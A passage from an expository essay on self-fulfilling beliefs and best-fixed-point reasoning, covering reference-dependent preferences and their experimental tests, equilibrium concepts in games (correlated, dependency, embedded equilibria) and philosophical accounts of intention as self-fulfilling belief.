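| 8 | 2 / −22 | −12 / 0 | Both | Buy |
| 15 | −5 / −15 | −40 / 0 | Both | Don't buy |
| 25 | −15 / −5 | −80 / 0 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

A shopper who expects to buy a good at 15 buys it, even though it is worth only 10 to her, because walking away would feel worse.

She can also be unsure what she will do. At a price of 15, buying looks better than not buying if her credence that she will buy is above 0.8, and worse if it is below, so she behaves like a threshold actuator. At exactly 0.8 the two options look equally good, so 0.8 is a third equilibrium, though an unstable one.

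Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person can form any plan she would carry out, and that she chooses the one with the highest expected utility. They call this plan the preferred personal equilibrium. Their reasoning closely resembles Demski's. Demski thinks choosing the best equilibrium is harder to include in Skyrms's procedure, which moves step by step towards one equilibrium and never compares them all.

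For the shopper, buying is worth 10 − p and not buying is worth 0, so she buys at any price up to 10, as the standard rule recommends. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that loss-averse people follow the standard rule whenever every available outcome is certain. Someone who expects the outcome with the highest consumption utility and gets it feels no gain or loss. Switching would give her less consumption utility, and the losses from switching would outweigh the gains. A plan to choose at random does worse, because she would then compare each outcome with the others she might have got.

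### How risk breaks the match

When outcomes are uncertain, the preferred equilibrium can differ from the best choice under the standard rule. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If her consumption utility equals her money, she should not insure under the standard rule, because the average loss is $50. With η = 1 and λ = 3, her choice depends on what she expected.

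| What she expected | Utility of insuring | Utility of taking the risk | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay nothing | −220 | −200 | Takes the risk |
| To insure | −55 | −90 | Insures |
| To take the risk | −115 | −100 | Takes the risk |

The first row describes someone surprised by the whole situation, so her expectation isn't an equilibrium. The other two rows are personal equilibria. Insuring has a utility of −55 and taking the risk −100, so insuring is the preferred equilibrium.

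The risk is worse than its average cost of $50 because she compares what she pays with what she might have paid. If she expects the risk and takes it, there is a 1/4 chance that she pays $100 when she might have paid nothing, which subtracts 300 from her utility, and a 1/4 chance that she pays nothing when she might have paid $100, which adds 100. On average, these comparisons subtract 50. In this theory, a premium she has planned for isn't a loss, so she can avoid the comparisons by insuring.

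Uncertain prices have a similar effect. Suppose our shopper expects the good to be free with probability k and otherwise too expensive to buy, but then sees a price in between. She will pay up to 5 + 5k, because the more likely she thought she was to get the good, the more she minds going without it. If she had instead been sure of buying it for 4, she would pay up to 12, more than it is worth to her. Under the standard rule, she would pay up to 10 in every case.

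A person may also be unable to keep to the plan that is best for her. Suppose the insurance costs $80. If she expects to buy it, then at the last moment buying has a utility of −80 and taking the risk −40, so she backs out. Since she can foresee this, she can't expect to insure. Her only equilibrium is to take the risk, which has a utility of −100. She would be better off if she could buy the insurance early enough for her expectations to adjust to her choice.

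Kőszegi and Rabin use a separate concept, "choice-acclimating" personal equilibrium, for early commitments of this kind. The agent compares plans by the utility each would give her once she had come to expect it, without asking whether she would carry it out at the last moment. She would then pay any premium up to $100 for the insurance. She would also turn down a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100, because it adds 10 in expected consumption utility but subtracts 18 in expected disappointment, net of the pleasure of winning. Kőszegi and Rabin compare this to a prisoner for whom a small chance of release makes staying in prison harder to bear.

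Both concepts apply the best-fixed-point rule, but with different actuators. If the agent decides at the last moment by expected utility, her belief map sends each expectation to whatever act then looks best. The fixed points of this map are the personal equilibria, and the best of them is the preferred personal equilibrium. If her expectation directly produces the act, every plan is a fixed point, and the best plan is the choice-acclimating equilibrium. The two answers in Damascus, 0.45 and 0.475, also differ because their actuators differ.

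### Do expectations set the reference point?

The television game show *Deal or No Deal* provides some evidence for the theory. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an analysis in which contestants turned down better offers after bad news in the previous few rounds, as if they were still comparing the offers with the prizes they had expected. Laboratory experiments can test the idea more directly, because the experimenter can change people's expectations and nothing else, but their results have been mixed.

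In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2011), people did a tedious task for as long as they liked. They had an equal chance of receiving their piece-rate earnings or a fixed fee, which was 3 euros for some and 7 euros for others. The fee doesn't change what an extra minute of work earns, so under the standard rule it shouldn't affect how long people work. But if a loss-averse person expects a one-half chance of 7 euros, earnings of 4 euros feel like a loss, and she has a reason to keep working. People with the higher fee did work longer and earn more.

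This finding has not held up very well. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reports that Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with a much larger sample and replicated it only weakly. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, varied expectations more widely. Under the theory, effort should change in only one direction as expectations rise, but they found substantial departures from this.

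Other experiments concern the endowment effect, people's tendency to keep an object they have been given instead of swapping it for another of similar value. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, people keep the object because they expect to. With η = 1 and λ = 3, someone who is given a mug and is almost certain she won't be able to swap it for a pen will keep the mug if offered the swap, unless the pen is worth more than twice as much to her. If she knows from the start that she will be able to swap, she should choose the one she likes better.

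Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster found support for this in 2011. But in the two experiments of *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List treated a mug and a pen alike except in how likely people were to end up owning each. They found no sign that expectations alone produced the endowment effect. In *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, Smith (2018) used a lottery to vary people's expectations and found that this had no effect on how much they valued a good.

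Some null results might be compatible with the theory, because its predictions depend on how people choose among several equilibria. Under Heffetz's formulas, with the same values of η and λ, people who choose their preferred equilibrium show an equally strong endowment effect until the chance of being allowed to swap exceeds 5/6, so raising that chance from 10% to 80% would not change the effect. At 90%, they would keep the mug unless the pen was worth more than one and a half times as much.

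Heffetz suggested another explanation, that a probability may not sink in when people are told it only a few minutes before they choose. He added repeated demonstrations of the random draws so that people could see how often each result came up. Behaviour then moved in the direction the theory predicts in two exchange experiments with 480 people in total, but not in two effort experiments with 127 and 120 people.

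The earlier tests relied on the assumption that everyone is loss-averse, which researchers question in the newest ones. A gain-seeking person, who cares more about gains than about equal losses, should respond to higher expectations in the opposite direction from a loss-averse person. If three quarters of the participants work two tasks more and one quarter work two tasks fewer, the average change is one task. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants.

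Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, therefore measured people's attitudes to gains and losses first and changed their expectations afterwards. Of the 1,524 participants, 500 were in an effort experiment and 1,024 in an exchange experiment. In the effort experiment, people chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe, with a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise they received either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The chance of the $20 was 5% in one condition and 45% in the other.

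In both experiments, about three quarters of the participants were loss-averse and one quarter were gain-seeking. The more loss-averse people were, the more they tended to respond to higher expectations in the predicted direction. Without measuring individual attitudes, the experiments would have given the theory much weaker support, or none. This is the best evidence so far that expectations influence the reference point, and it helps explain why smaller studies disagreed.

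The theory still doesn't fit all of the data. Gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction to loss-averse people, as predicted, in only one of the two experiments. In the other, they responded in the same direction, though less strongly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues think that other influences besides expectations probably affect people's choices, such as what they already have, what they pay attention to and which numbers they have just seen.

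## Games in which others can see the prediction

In a game, other players may find out what someone expects to do and respond to it, whereas a shopper's expectations about what she will buy change only her own feelings. Unlike Death in the Death in Damascus problem, these other players have interests of their own. Mennen thought that this could explain why a rational player would choose at random, and partly explain how players settle on good equilibria. The explanation of random choice works well, but the claims about good equilibria need extra conditions.

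### Why a player would randomise

In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players pick heads half the time, and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. This is slightly odd, because the expected-utility rule permits the first player to toss a coin but gives her no reason to. Against an opponent who picks heads half the time, she wins half the time whether she picks heads, picks tails or tosses a coin.

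Suppose an agent and her opponent each pick heads or tails, she wins if the picks match, and her opponent can see her credence q that she will pick heads. A copying actuator makes her pick heads with probability q, so every credence is correct once she holds it. The opponent picks tails when q is above 1/2 and heads when it is below, so she wins with probability 1 − q or q, whichever is smaller. She wins 40% of the time if her credence is 0.6, never if she is certain of her pick, and half the time if her credence is 0.5. She therefore has a reason to hold a credence of 0.5, which gives her the best chance of winning.

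Mennen argues that decision theory usually treats the outcome as depending only on the act, which leaves no use for randomness. If strategies are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on), then when a player's belief about her own act changes, the other players' beliefs also change, and so do their acts.

### Doing better than any equilibrium

Suppose one player always gives the best response, and the other knows this and picks the best fixed point. Mennen claims the result will be the Nash equilibrium that is best for the second player. A small game is a counterexample to this claim as stated. Row picks U or D, Column picks L or R, and each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

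| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row's payoff is 1 higher from U than from D, so she plays U in any Nash equilibrium. Column's best response to U is L, so the only equilibrium is UL, where Row gets 2 and Column gets 1.

Now let Column see Row's credence q that she will play U, and let a copying actuator produce her act. L is worth q to Column and R is worth 1 − q, so he plays L if q is above 1/2 and R if it is below. Every mixture of U and D is still a fixed point, and its value to Row is

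V(q) = 1 + q if q > 1/2,

V(q) = 3 + q if q < 1/2.

Certainty of U gives Row 2, as in the equilibrium, but certainty of D gives her 3. With a credence of 0.49 in U she gets 3.49, because Column still plays R and she plays U nearly half the time. At exactly 1/2 Column is indifferent. If he then plays R, he gets only 0.5 and Row gets 3.5, more than at any other fixed point. This is her commitment payoff, the most she can get by fixing a strategy that Column sees and answers.

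If Column broke the tie by playing L, Row would get 1.5 at 1/2, and there would be no best fixed point, since 0.499 would be better than 0.49, 0.4999 better still, and so on. Mennen's method of filling in jumps adds a fixed point at which Row's credence is 1/2 and Column plays R. But Row gets 3.5 there only if Column actually plays R.

The claim fails because a Nash equilibrium requires Row's act to be a best response to Column's, and the best-fixed-point rule doesn't. When Row's credence is 1/2 and Column plays R, U is worth 4 to her and D is worth 3, so she would switch to U if she took Column's act as given. To make the claim true, we must add that Row best responds to what she expects Column to do. Her belief map then sends her belief about Column to her own best act, and her credence about herself to Column's best act. With the jumps filled in, the fixed points of this map are exactly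 the Nash equilibria, and Row picks the one she likes best. In this game she is left with UL and a payoff of 2.

In some games the extra condition makes no difference. If Column breaks ties in Row's favour, her commitment payoff is at least as high as her best Nash equilibrium payoff, because she can commit to her part of that equilibrium and Column's part is then one of his best responses. The two payoffs are equal in zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, and in games where both players like the same outcome best. Column must also see the credence. If he can't, and expects U, he plays L whatever Row believes, and her best fixed point is certainty of U.

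### When both players choose their beliefs

Mennen thinks it is unclear what happens if both players pick the best fixed point, because the result depends on what would have happened if one of them had adopted a different strategy. Mennen would at least expect them to reach Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

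In the prisoner's dilemma, everything depends on the missing assumption. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let x be one player's credence that she will cooperate and y the other player's credence that he will. If both have copying actuators that draw independently, her expected utility is

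1 − x + 2y.

If she supposes that y would stay the same whatever x she adopted, her best choice is x = 0. When both players reason like this, they defect and get 1 each. If she supposes that y would always equal x, her expected utility is 1 + x, so her best choice is x = 1. When both reason like this, they cooperate and get 2 each. The players predict each other correctly in both cases.

Neither result is a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, because this game doesn't have one. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both players. In general, Mennen's claim can mean at most that the players will reach an equilibrium such that no other equilibrium is better for both.

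Even this is doubtful when the players have different favourites. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) discusses a standard example in which Ann and Bob each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Going to Bach together is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, going to Stravinsky together is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and going to different concerts is worth nothing to either. Both ways of meeting are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, and they get 2/3 each on average. This is worse for both than either way of meeting, so neither would pick it. But if Ann adopts her best fixed point and Bob adopts his, each wrongly predicts that the other will come along, so she goes to Bach, he goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

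A fair compromise would be to toss a coin to decide which concert they both attend, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. They can correctly believe they will do this only if they share a source of randomness. Suppose both believe that they will go together to Bach or to Stravinsky, each with probability 1/2. If their actuators draw independently, they will meet only half the time and get 0.75 each on average, so the belief is false. If both actuators read the same coin, the belief is a fixed point. The set of correct beliefs therefore depends on how the players' actuators are connected, as well as on the payoffs.

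*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) supplies the assumption that Mennen left open, for games in which players take turns. Each player supposes that if they had acted differently, the others would have foreseen it. In one example, Peter can end the game at once, leaving both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. By the usual reasoning, Mary would cheat, so Peter ends the game. Under the paper's assumption, Mary reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and she would never have had a turn. So she cooperates, and Peter, foreseeing this, trusts her, and they get 1 each.

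Fourny and colleagues define the outcome as a fixed point, meaning that the players would still bring it about if they all knew it in advance. They prove that this outcome exists, is unique and is Pareto-optimal if everyone can see all earlier moves and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. This supports part of what Mennen expected, but the outcome needn't be a Nash equilibrium. Once Peter has trusted Mary, she would get 2 by cheating, and someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would say that she should cheat. Fourny and colleagues consider both kinds of player rational and think the two differ only in what they assume about the past.

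### One's own act as part of the uncertain world

A shared coin is a simple case of what the game theorist Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of acts at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only that player's own act. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey.

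Spohn illustrates this with the game of Hawk and Dove. Two players are each gentle or aggressive. If both are gentle they get 6 each, and if both are aggressive they get 0. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 7 and the gentle one gets 2. In the equilibrium where both randomise independently, each gets about 4.67 on average. A mediator could instead privately tell each player what to do. Half the time both are told to be gentle, and otherwise one of them, picked at random, is told to be aggressive and the other gentle. Someone who hears "aggressive" knows that the other will be gentle, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Someone who hears "gentle" thinks the other will be gentle with probability 2/3, so either act is worth about 4.67. Nobody gains by disobeying, and each player averages 5.25. Always telling both to be gentle wouldn't get them 6 each, because either could then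 get 7 by switching alone.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) showed that correlated equilibria don't require a mediator. A state of the world in his model settles everything that anyone might be uncertain about, including what each player does, so a player's probabilities over states also cover the player's own act. Each player learns something about the state. Aumann proved that if the players start from the same probabilities, and in every state each takes the act with the highest expected utility given what he or she has learned, their acts follow a correlated equilibrium.

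The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives a short proof. In each state, a player's act does at least as well, given her information, as any other act she could have chosen on the same information. Averaging over all the states preserves this inequality, and the averaged inequality defines a correlated equilibrium. If the players start from different probabilities, the result is weaker, because each of them is then in equilibrium only according to his or her own probabilities. Forges and Ray (2024) stress that this foundation doesn't depend on Nash equilibrium.

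On Aumann's view, the probabilities in a mixed strategy represent what the other players don't know, so nobody needs to toss a coin. On Mennen's account, by contrast, a player has a reason to be uncertain about herself. Aumann's player has a probability for her own act only before she gets her information. When she chooses, she applies the expected-utility rule using her credences about the others, and her earlier credence about herself plays no part.

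### Dependency equilibria

Correlated equilibria don't allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player whom the mediator tells to cooperate can get 1 more by defecting, since the other player will follow his own message regardless. Spohn proposed a different test for players who regard their acts as connected. A joint probability distribution p over both players' acts is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every act with positive probability has the highest expected utility, where each act's expected utility is conditional on that act. When Ann considers another act, she uses the probabilities that p gives Bob's acts if she does that other act.

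| Equilibrium | What Ann assumes about Bob when she considers another act | Value of defecting when both are certain to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | He keeps to his strategy | 3 |
| Correlated | He follows the message he has received | 3 |
| Dependency | His act has its probability given her new act | 1, if he would also defect |

The prisoner's dilemma has a continuous range of dependency equilibria. In one, both players cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.125. If Ann cooperates, Bob does so with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is also worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. A similar equilibrium exists for every probability x of cooperating, with both acts worth 1 + x. At x = 1, both players cooperate for certain.

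At that end of the range, the probability of Bob's act given that Ann defects is 0/0. Spohn handles this by taking a sequence of beliefs that leave a little doubt about everything and letting the doubt shrink to zero. If Ann thinks that both will almost certainly cooperate and that otherwise both will probably defect, defecting is worth about 1 to her however small the doubt is. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that a slightly stricter definition of these limiting cases would exclude some Nash equilibria.

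Spohn proves that any definite pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. In the game between Row and Column, DR gives them 3 and 1, compared with 2 and 1 in the Nash equilibrium, so it is a dependency equilibrium. The mixture that gives Row 3.5 is not one, because she would be playing U and D equally often although U is worth 4 and D only 3, and a player who maximises conditional expected utility would drop D. The best-fixed-point rule gives Row more than DR does because it evaluates her whole strategy rather than each act separately.

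Dependency equilibria can also be very bad for a player. In matching pennies, suppose that both players believe their picks will always match, with heads and tails equally likely. The second player then loses whichever side he picks, so neither act is better for him, and this counts as an equilibrium. As with the self-prediction rule, being in equilibrium rules out very little. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria form a set of high dimension. Equilibria that allow only certain players' acts to depend on each other lie in between. Spohn is mainly interested in the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibria, but the definition doesn't require the players to pick one of those.

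Spohn shelved the idea for years because it seemed to require a causal loop, in which Ann's act depends on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. He later answered that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus with the same main title, uses the two prisoners as an example. The prisoners have long committed crimes together and have had plenty of time to influence how each other thinks. When the police put them in separate cells, they can no longer affect each other, but they can still believe that they will act alike.

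A common cause isn't enough to justify cooperating, as the smoking example in Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* shows. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who wants to smoke should then do so, since abstaining won't remove the gene. Now suppose that smoking is still harmless but the desire itself causes cancer. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Spohn thinks that Newcomb's problem is like the second case if the predictor responds to the agent's decision, and that even a causal decision theorist should then take one box. The best-fixed-point rule likewise distinguishes a predictor that reads the agent's credence from one that reads its DNA.

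For this to work, the agent must have decided before the predictor acts. Spohn suggests that people who start to deliberate in front of the boxes may discover that they were committed to one-boxing all along, and admits that this may be the weak part of the account. The prisoners face the same difficulty, because a prisoner who can still reconsider in her cell without affecting her partner has a reason to defect. Spohn accepts that players are free to break the connection between them, and that they defect if they do.

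The probabilities in p include a probability for Ann's own act, which is surprising because Spohn objects to deliberating agents having such probabilities. He interprets them as other people's beliefs about what Ann will do. Ann herself needs only the probabilities of Bob's acts given each of hers.

### Agents that predict themselves and each other

Spohn and colleagues show that players who repeatedly revise their beliefs by certain simple rules can end up in a dependency equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues study learning agents with hypotheses about whole "universes", which include the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents. After every round, an agent updates the weights of its hypotheses using both what it did and what it observed, so its own act can be evidence about the others. If the other player runs the same program in some of these hypotheses, then cooperating raises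 the probability that the other player is cooperating too. Such similarities may be common among AI systems built from the same base model, or among organisms that share genes.

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions. Each agent's strategy must be the best one according to its own beliefs when it predicts the others using probabilities conditional on its own acts, and each agent's predictions must match what happens. In the approximate version, an agent's probabilities may be off by up to ε for any event in the future course of play.

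They prove that agents who plan optimally in an endlessly repeated game, and who can see one another's past acts, converge to such equilibria. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which the agents are in an approximate equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. This requires the grain of uncertainty, so that no history has probability zero, and a "grain of truth". An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if, for some constant above zero, the agent's probability for every history is at least that constant times the true probability. Beliefs that give the true universe a positive starting weight meet this condition.

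This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose that agent A's hypotheses don't include the strategy that B will use. If we add B's strategy to A's hypotheses, A may plan differently, and B's hypotheses may not include A's new strategy. Adding that strategy may change B's strategy in turn. The set of hypotheses must therefore already include the agents that plan with it, which makes it a kind of fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues construct such sets using reflective oracles and a related device of their own.

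The paper's main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. An agent that knows the other player is an exact copy expects both to cooperate or both to defect. It therefore expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Each agent correctly predicted that both would cooperate, so this is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

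In the repeated version, the agents don't know that they are copies. Each cares only about the current round's payoff and starts with some credence that the other is a copy rather than a player with a strategy drawn at random from a known pool. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy, since both get 2 instead of 1, and otherwise loses 1 whatever the other does. So an agent cooperates once its credence that the other is a copy is above 1/2.

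Suppose this credence starts at 0.1. Both agents defect. As they are in fact copies, they go on making the same choice in every round, which would take some luck if they were unrelated. If a strategy from the pool has a 0.2 chance of defecting three times in a row against a defector, three rounds of joint defection raise the credence to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36.

If the chance of six defections in a row is 0.1, each agent's credence that the other is a copy is about 0.53 after six rounds. By then the agents have switched to cooperating, and they continue to do so. But if at least one in nine strategies in the pool would defect forever against a defector, the credence never rises above 1/2, and the two copies defect forever. Both patterns are consistent with the convergence theorem. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high initial credence in copies, since a universe with two identical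 agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents.

These agents predict their own acts, but they choose by planning rather than by the self-prediction rule. An agent that strongly expects to defect would still cooperate if its credence that it faces a copy were above 1/2. Twins with copying actuators would instead act as they predict they will. If both always had the same credence q in cooperating, each would get 1 + q on average, so q = 1 would be their best fixed point, but their self-predictions would be just as accurate at q = 0.

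If the agents' beliefs about themselves and about the others start out independent, an agent's own act gives it no evidence about the others. The theorem then reduces to a 1993 result of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, that learning agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium. So self-prediction is not enough to produce the cooperation, which comes entirely from treating one's own act as evidence, as in evidential decision theory.

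Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the agents are right about acts they no longer take. Two agents that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. Even if they are unrelated, they can keep cooperating because each wrongly believes that the other would match a defection. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define an "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents judge untaken acts by the same account of how they are related. Mutual cooperation between twins meets this stricter condition if, on that account, twins act alike.

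### Maximising and seeking fixed points as two kinds of goal

In all of these theories, players want high payoffs, and fixed points describe the outcomes they reach. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) treats reaching a fixed point as a goal in its own right. It represents an agent's situation as a function p from choices to outcomes, and the agent's goal as a rule that takes p and returns the outcomes the agent would count as good. One such rule is to maximise, and another, if choices and outcomes are the same kind of thing, is to look for an x with p(x) = x.

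A maximiser needs to know only which outcomes are possible, but a fixed-point seeker also needs to know which choice leads to which outcome. For example, the functions p(x) = x and p(x) = −x can both produce any number, so a maximiser would count the same outcomes as good under either. But every number is a fixed point of the first function, while the only fixed point of the second is 0.

Hedges and colleagues give the example of three judges who choose between contestants A and B by majority vote. One judge might want A to win. Another might be what they call Keynesian, which means she doesn't care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. The two kinds of judge would vote as follows.

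| Votes of the other two judges | Judge who wants A to win | Keynesian judge | Keynesian judge who also prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for A | Either | A | A |
| Both for B | Either | B | B |
| One each | A | Either | A |

When the other two agree, the judge's vote can't change the result, just as a forecast can't change tomorrow's weather, so only one vote matches the result. When they split, the judge's own vote decides the result, so either vote matches, just as any credence is correct with a copying actuator. The goal of matching the result therefore determines the vote only when the other two agree, and the goal of getting the preferred result determines it only when they split. The last column, which isn't in Hedges and colleagues' paper, combines the goals in the same order as the best-fixed-point rule. The judge first looks for votes that match the result, and then chooses among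 them by preference.

One could also describe the Keynesian judge as a maximiser who gets a utility of 1 for voting for the winner and 0 otherwise. Hedges and colleagues accept this, but object that whoever assigns these utilities must first work out who wins after each vote, which is the problem the judge is trying to solve. They also treat a fixed-point seeker as equally satisfied with any outcome when there is no fixed point, whereas the best-fixed-point rule then recommends nothing.

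Two people who only want to eat lunch at the same restaurant are also fixed-point seekers in this sense, since each wants to choose whatever the other chooses. Meeting at either restaurant satisfies both of them. If both prefer the food at one restaurant, that can settle where they go, but if they disagree about the food, they are in the same position as Ann and Bob.

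## Is a decision a belief about what one will do?

A robot with a copying actuator decides only by forming a belief about how likely it is to act. Some philosophers think people decide in much the same way, so that deciding to go to bed is just forming a special kind of belief that one will. Critics reply that no belief about the future, however reliable, can replace making up one's mind.

### Knowing one's acts without watching them

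In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that people usually know what they are doing without observing it. Someone who is opening a window can say so at once, while an onlooker has to watch to find out.

Anscombe compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his list. If the man's own list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, he made his mistake in the shop, and changing the list wouldn't fix it. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because a belief is supposed to fit the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world fit it.

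If an actuator makes an agent act with the probability the agent assigns to acting, the agent's credence works like both a prediction and an instruction. It is incorrect if it doesn't match how often the agent acts, and it also brings about the act it predicts.

David Velleman thinks an intention is a belief of this double kind. Tamsin, who was choosing between bed and her book, had an extra motive to do whatever she expected to do. For Velleman, her decision to go to bed is her belief that she will go, provided she forms that belief because of what she wants and knows that it will make itself true. Since the belief that she will stay up would also come true, he thinks she may form either belief.

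Fernandes quotes an example that Velleman adapted from Anscombe, in which a nurse takes a patient wherever the doctor says the patient will go. Even if the doctor has conclusive evidence about what he will say, and therefore about where the patient will end up, he would still be right if he said something else. Velleman thinks such cases explain why people feel free when they deliberate. They notice that they could correctly affirm that they will do any of several things, and mistake this for a real possibility of doing any of them.

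He accepts an odd consequence of his account. If Tamsin were so tired that she would go to bed whatever she expected, her belief map would be flat, like the map for tomorrow's weather. Because her belief would make no difference, she couldn't decide to go to bed.

Jim Joyce and Jenann Ismael don't rely on an extra motive. On their view, Tamsin's decision is a belief about the decision itself, and believing that she decides to go to bed makes it true that she decides to. They compare this to promising, where saying "I promise" makes the promise. But the decision must still get Tamsin out of her chair, so their account needs an actuator too.

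### No support until the belief exists

Paul Grice raised a difficulty for such theories in 1971. Suppose a man will go to London only if he accepts that he will go. Other people can learn that he accepts it and conclude that he will go. But he can't come to accept it this way, because the evidence he needs includes the fact that he already accepts it.

*The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016) examines a simpler case. An eccentric millionaire promises you a million dollars on the sole condition that you expect to become a millionaire, and you have no other way of becoming one. You have no evidence for this belief until you hold it, and then you have excellent evidence. Grice's reasoning even seems to show that, before you hold it, you should expect to stay poor, because you don't yet believe that you will be a millionaire and so won't get the money.

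Antill thinks this conclusion is mistaken because it assumes that what you believed when you started thinking is settled, whereas the money depends on what you believe when you finish. To find out whether you will be a millionaire, you must find out whether you believe that you will. People normally answer a question about what they believe by considering the facts, so you have to ask again whether you will be a millionaire. Your evidence therefore supports neither belief nor disbelief. It doesn't support suspending judgment either, since that would require you to have weighed the evidence and found it inconclusive, and you never finish weighing it.

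An agent with a copying actuator is in the same position, because nothing it could learn about the world settles its credences about its own acts.

Fernandes objects to Velleman's permission with the example of a child, Carlo. He has found that he gets whatever present he expects from Santa (within reason), because his mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. If he expected a toy bear, his belief would be true, and so would a belief that he'll get a train. But Fernandes thinks he isn't justified in forming either belief, even if he knows that his mother buys what he expects.

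This seems right about what Carlo's evidence supports, but it is less convincing as advice. Carlo gains nothing by waiting, because there will be no evidence about his present until he expects something.

Another of Fernandes's examples is harder to answer. Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim across a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is too frightened to form the belief, and he knows this. He doesn't feel free to swim, even though the belief would come true if he formed it. So a belief's being self-fulfilling isn't enough to make a person free to act on it, because she must also be able to form it. Fernandes argues that Velleman's theory tacitly assumes an ability to form beliefs at will, and that most of the theory's explanation comes from this ability.

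The self-prediction rule has the same gap. Demski's agent fills it by comparing fixed points, but the formal theory doesn't address the psychological question of whether people can do anything like this with their beliefs.

### Having a true belief and finding out what is true

Velleman defends his permission by asking why rules meant to help people reach the truth should forbid a belief that would be true. Antill replies that this confuses the aim of ending up with a true belief with the aim of finding out whether a given thing is true. If you know that you will be right whatever you conclude about the million dollars, you have achieved the first aim, but you still don't know whether you will get the money.

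The two aims usually go together, but they can also conflict in the opposite way, when a claim is true but would be false if the person believed it. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true of someone. But if she came to believe it, she would be wrong, because she would then believe that it is raining.

The distinction matters because reasons for belief work differently from reasons for acting. Thirst is a good enough reason to drink lemonade, and it is also a good enough reason to drink iced tea. But a reason that shows something to be true also shows that its opposite is false, so it can't support both. In a later article, *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), Antill adds that even philosophers who tolerate a good deal of reasonable disagreement almost all agree that the same rule shouldn't permit the same person, in the same situation, both to believe something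 and to disbelieve it.

Antill argues that one may form a self-fulfilling belief, and that in such cases one should believe whatever would be best if it were true. He distinguishes reasons that show it would be good to have a belief from reasons that show it would be good if the belief were true. A bribe for believing that pigs can fly is a reason of the first kind, and it doesn't support the claim that pigs can fly. But when one controls the outcome, reasons of the second kind can settle what is true. For example, a diner finds out what she will have for dinner by considering what would be nice and ordering it. Antill suggests, more tentatively, that someone whose beliefs fulfil themselves has the same sort of control.

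This is very close to the best-fixed-point rule. The main difference is that Demski separates correctness, an epistemic constraint, from utility, an instrumental one, while Antill counts the goodness of the outcome as a reason to believe it will happen, though a different kind of reason from evidence. The two also differ when a belief only partly brings about its own truth. The placebo patient's best fixed point is a credence of 0.9, and certainty of a cure would be incorrect. Antill sets such cases aside by counting a belief as self-fulfilling only if holding it is enough to make it true.

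### Choosing credences for their accuracy

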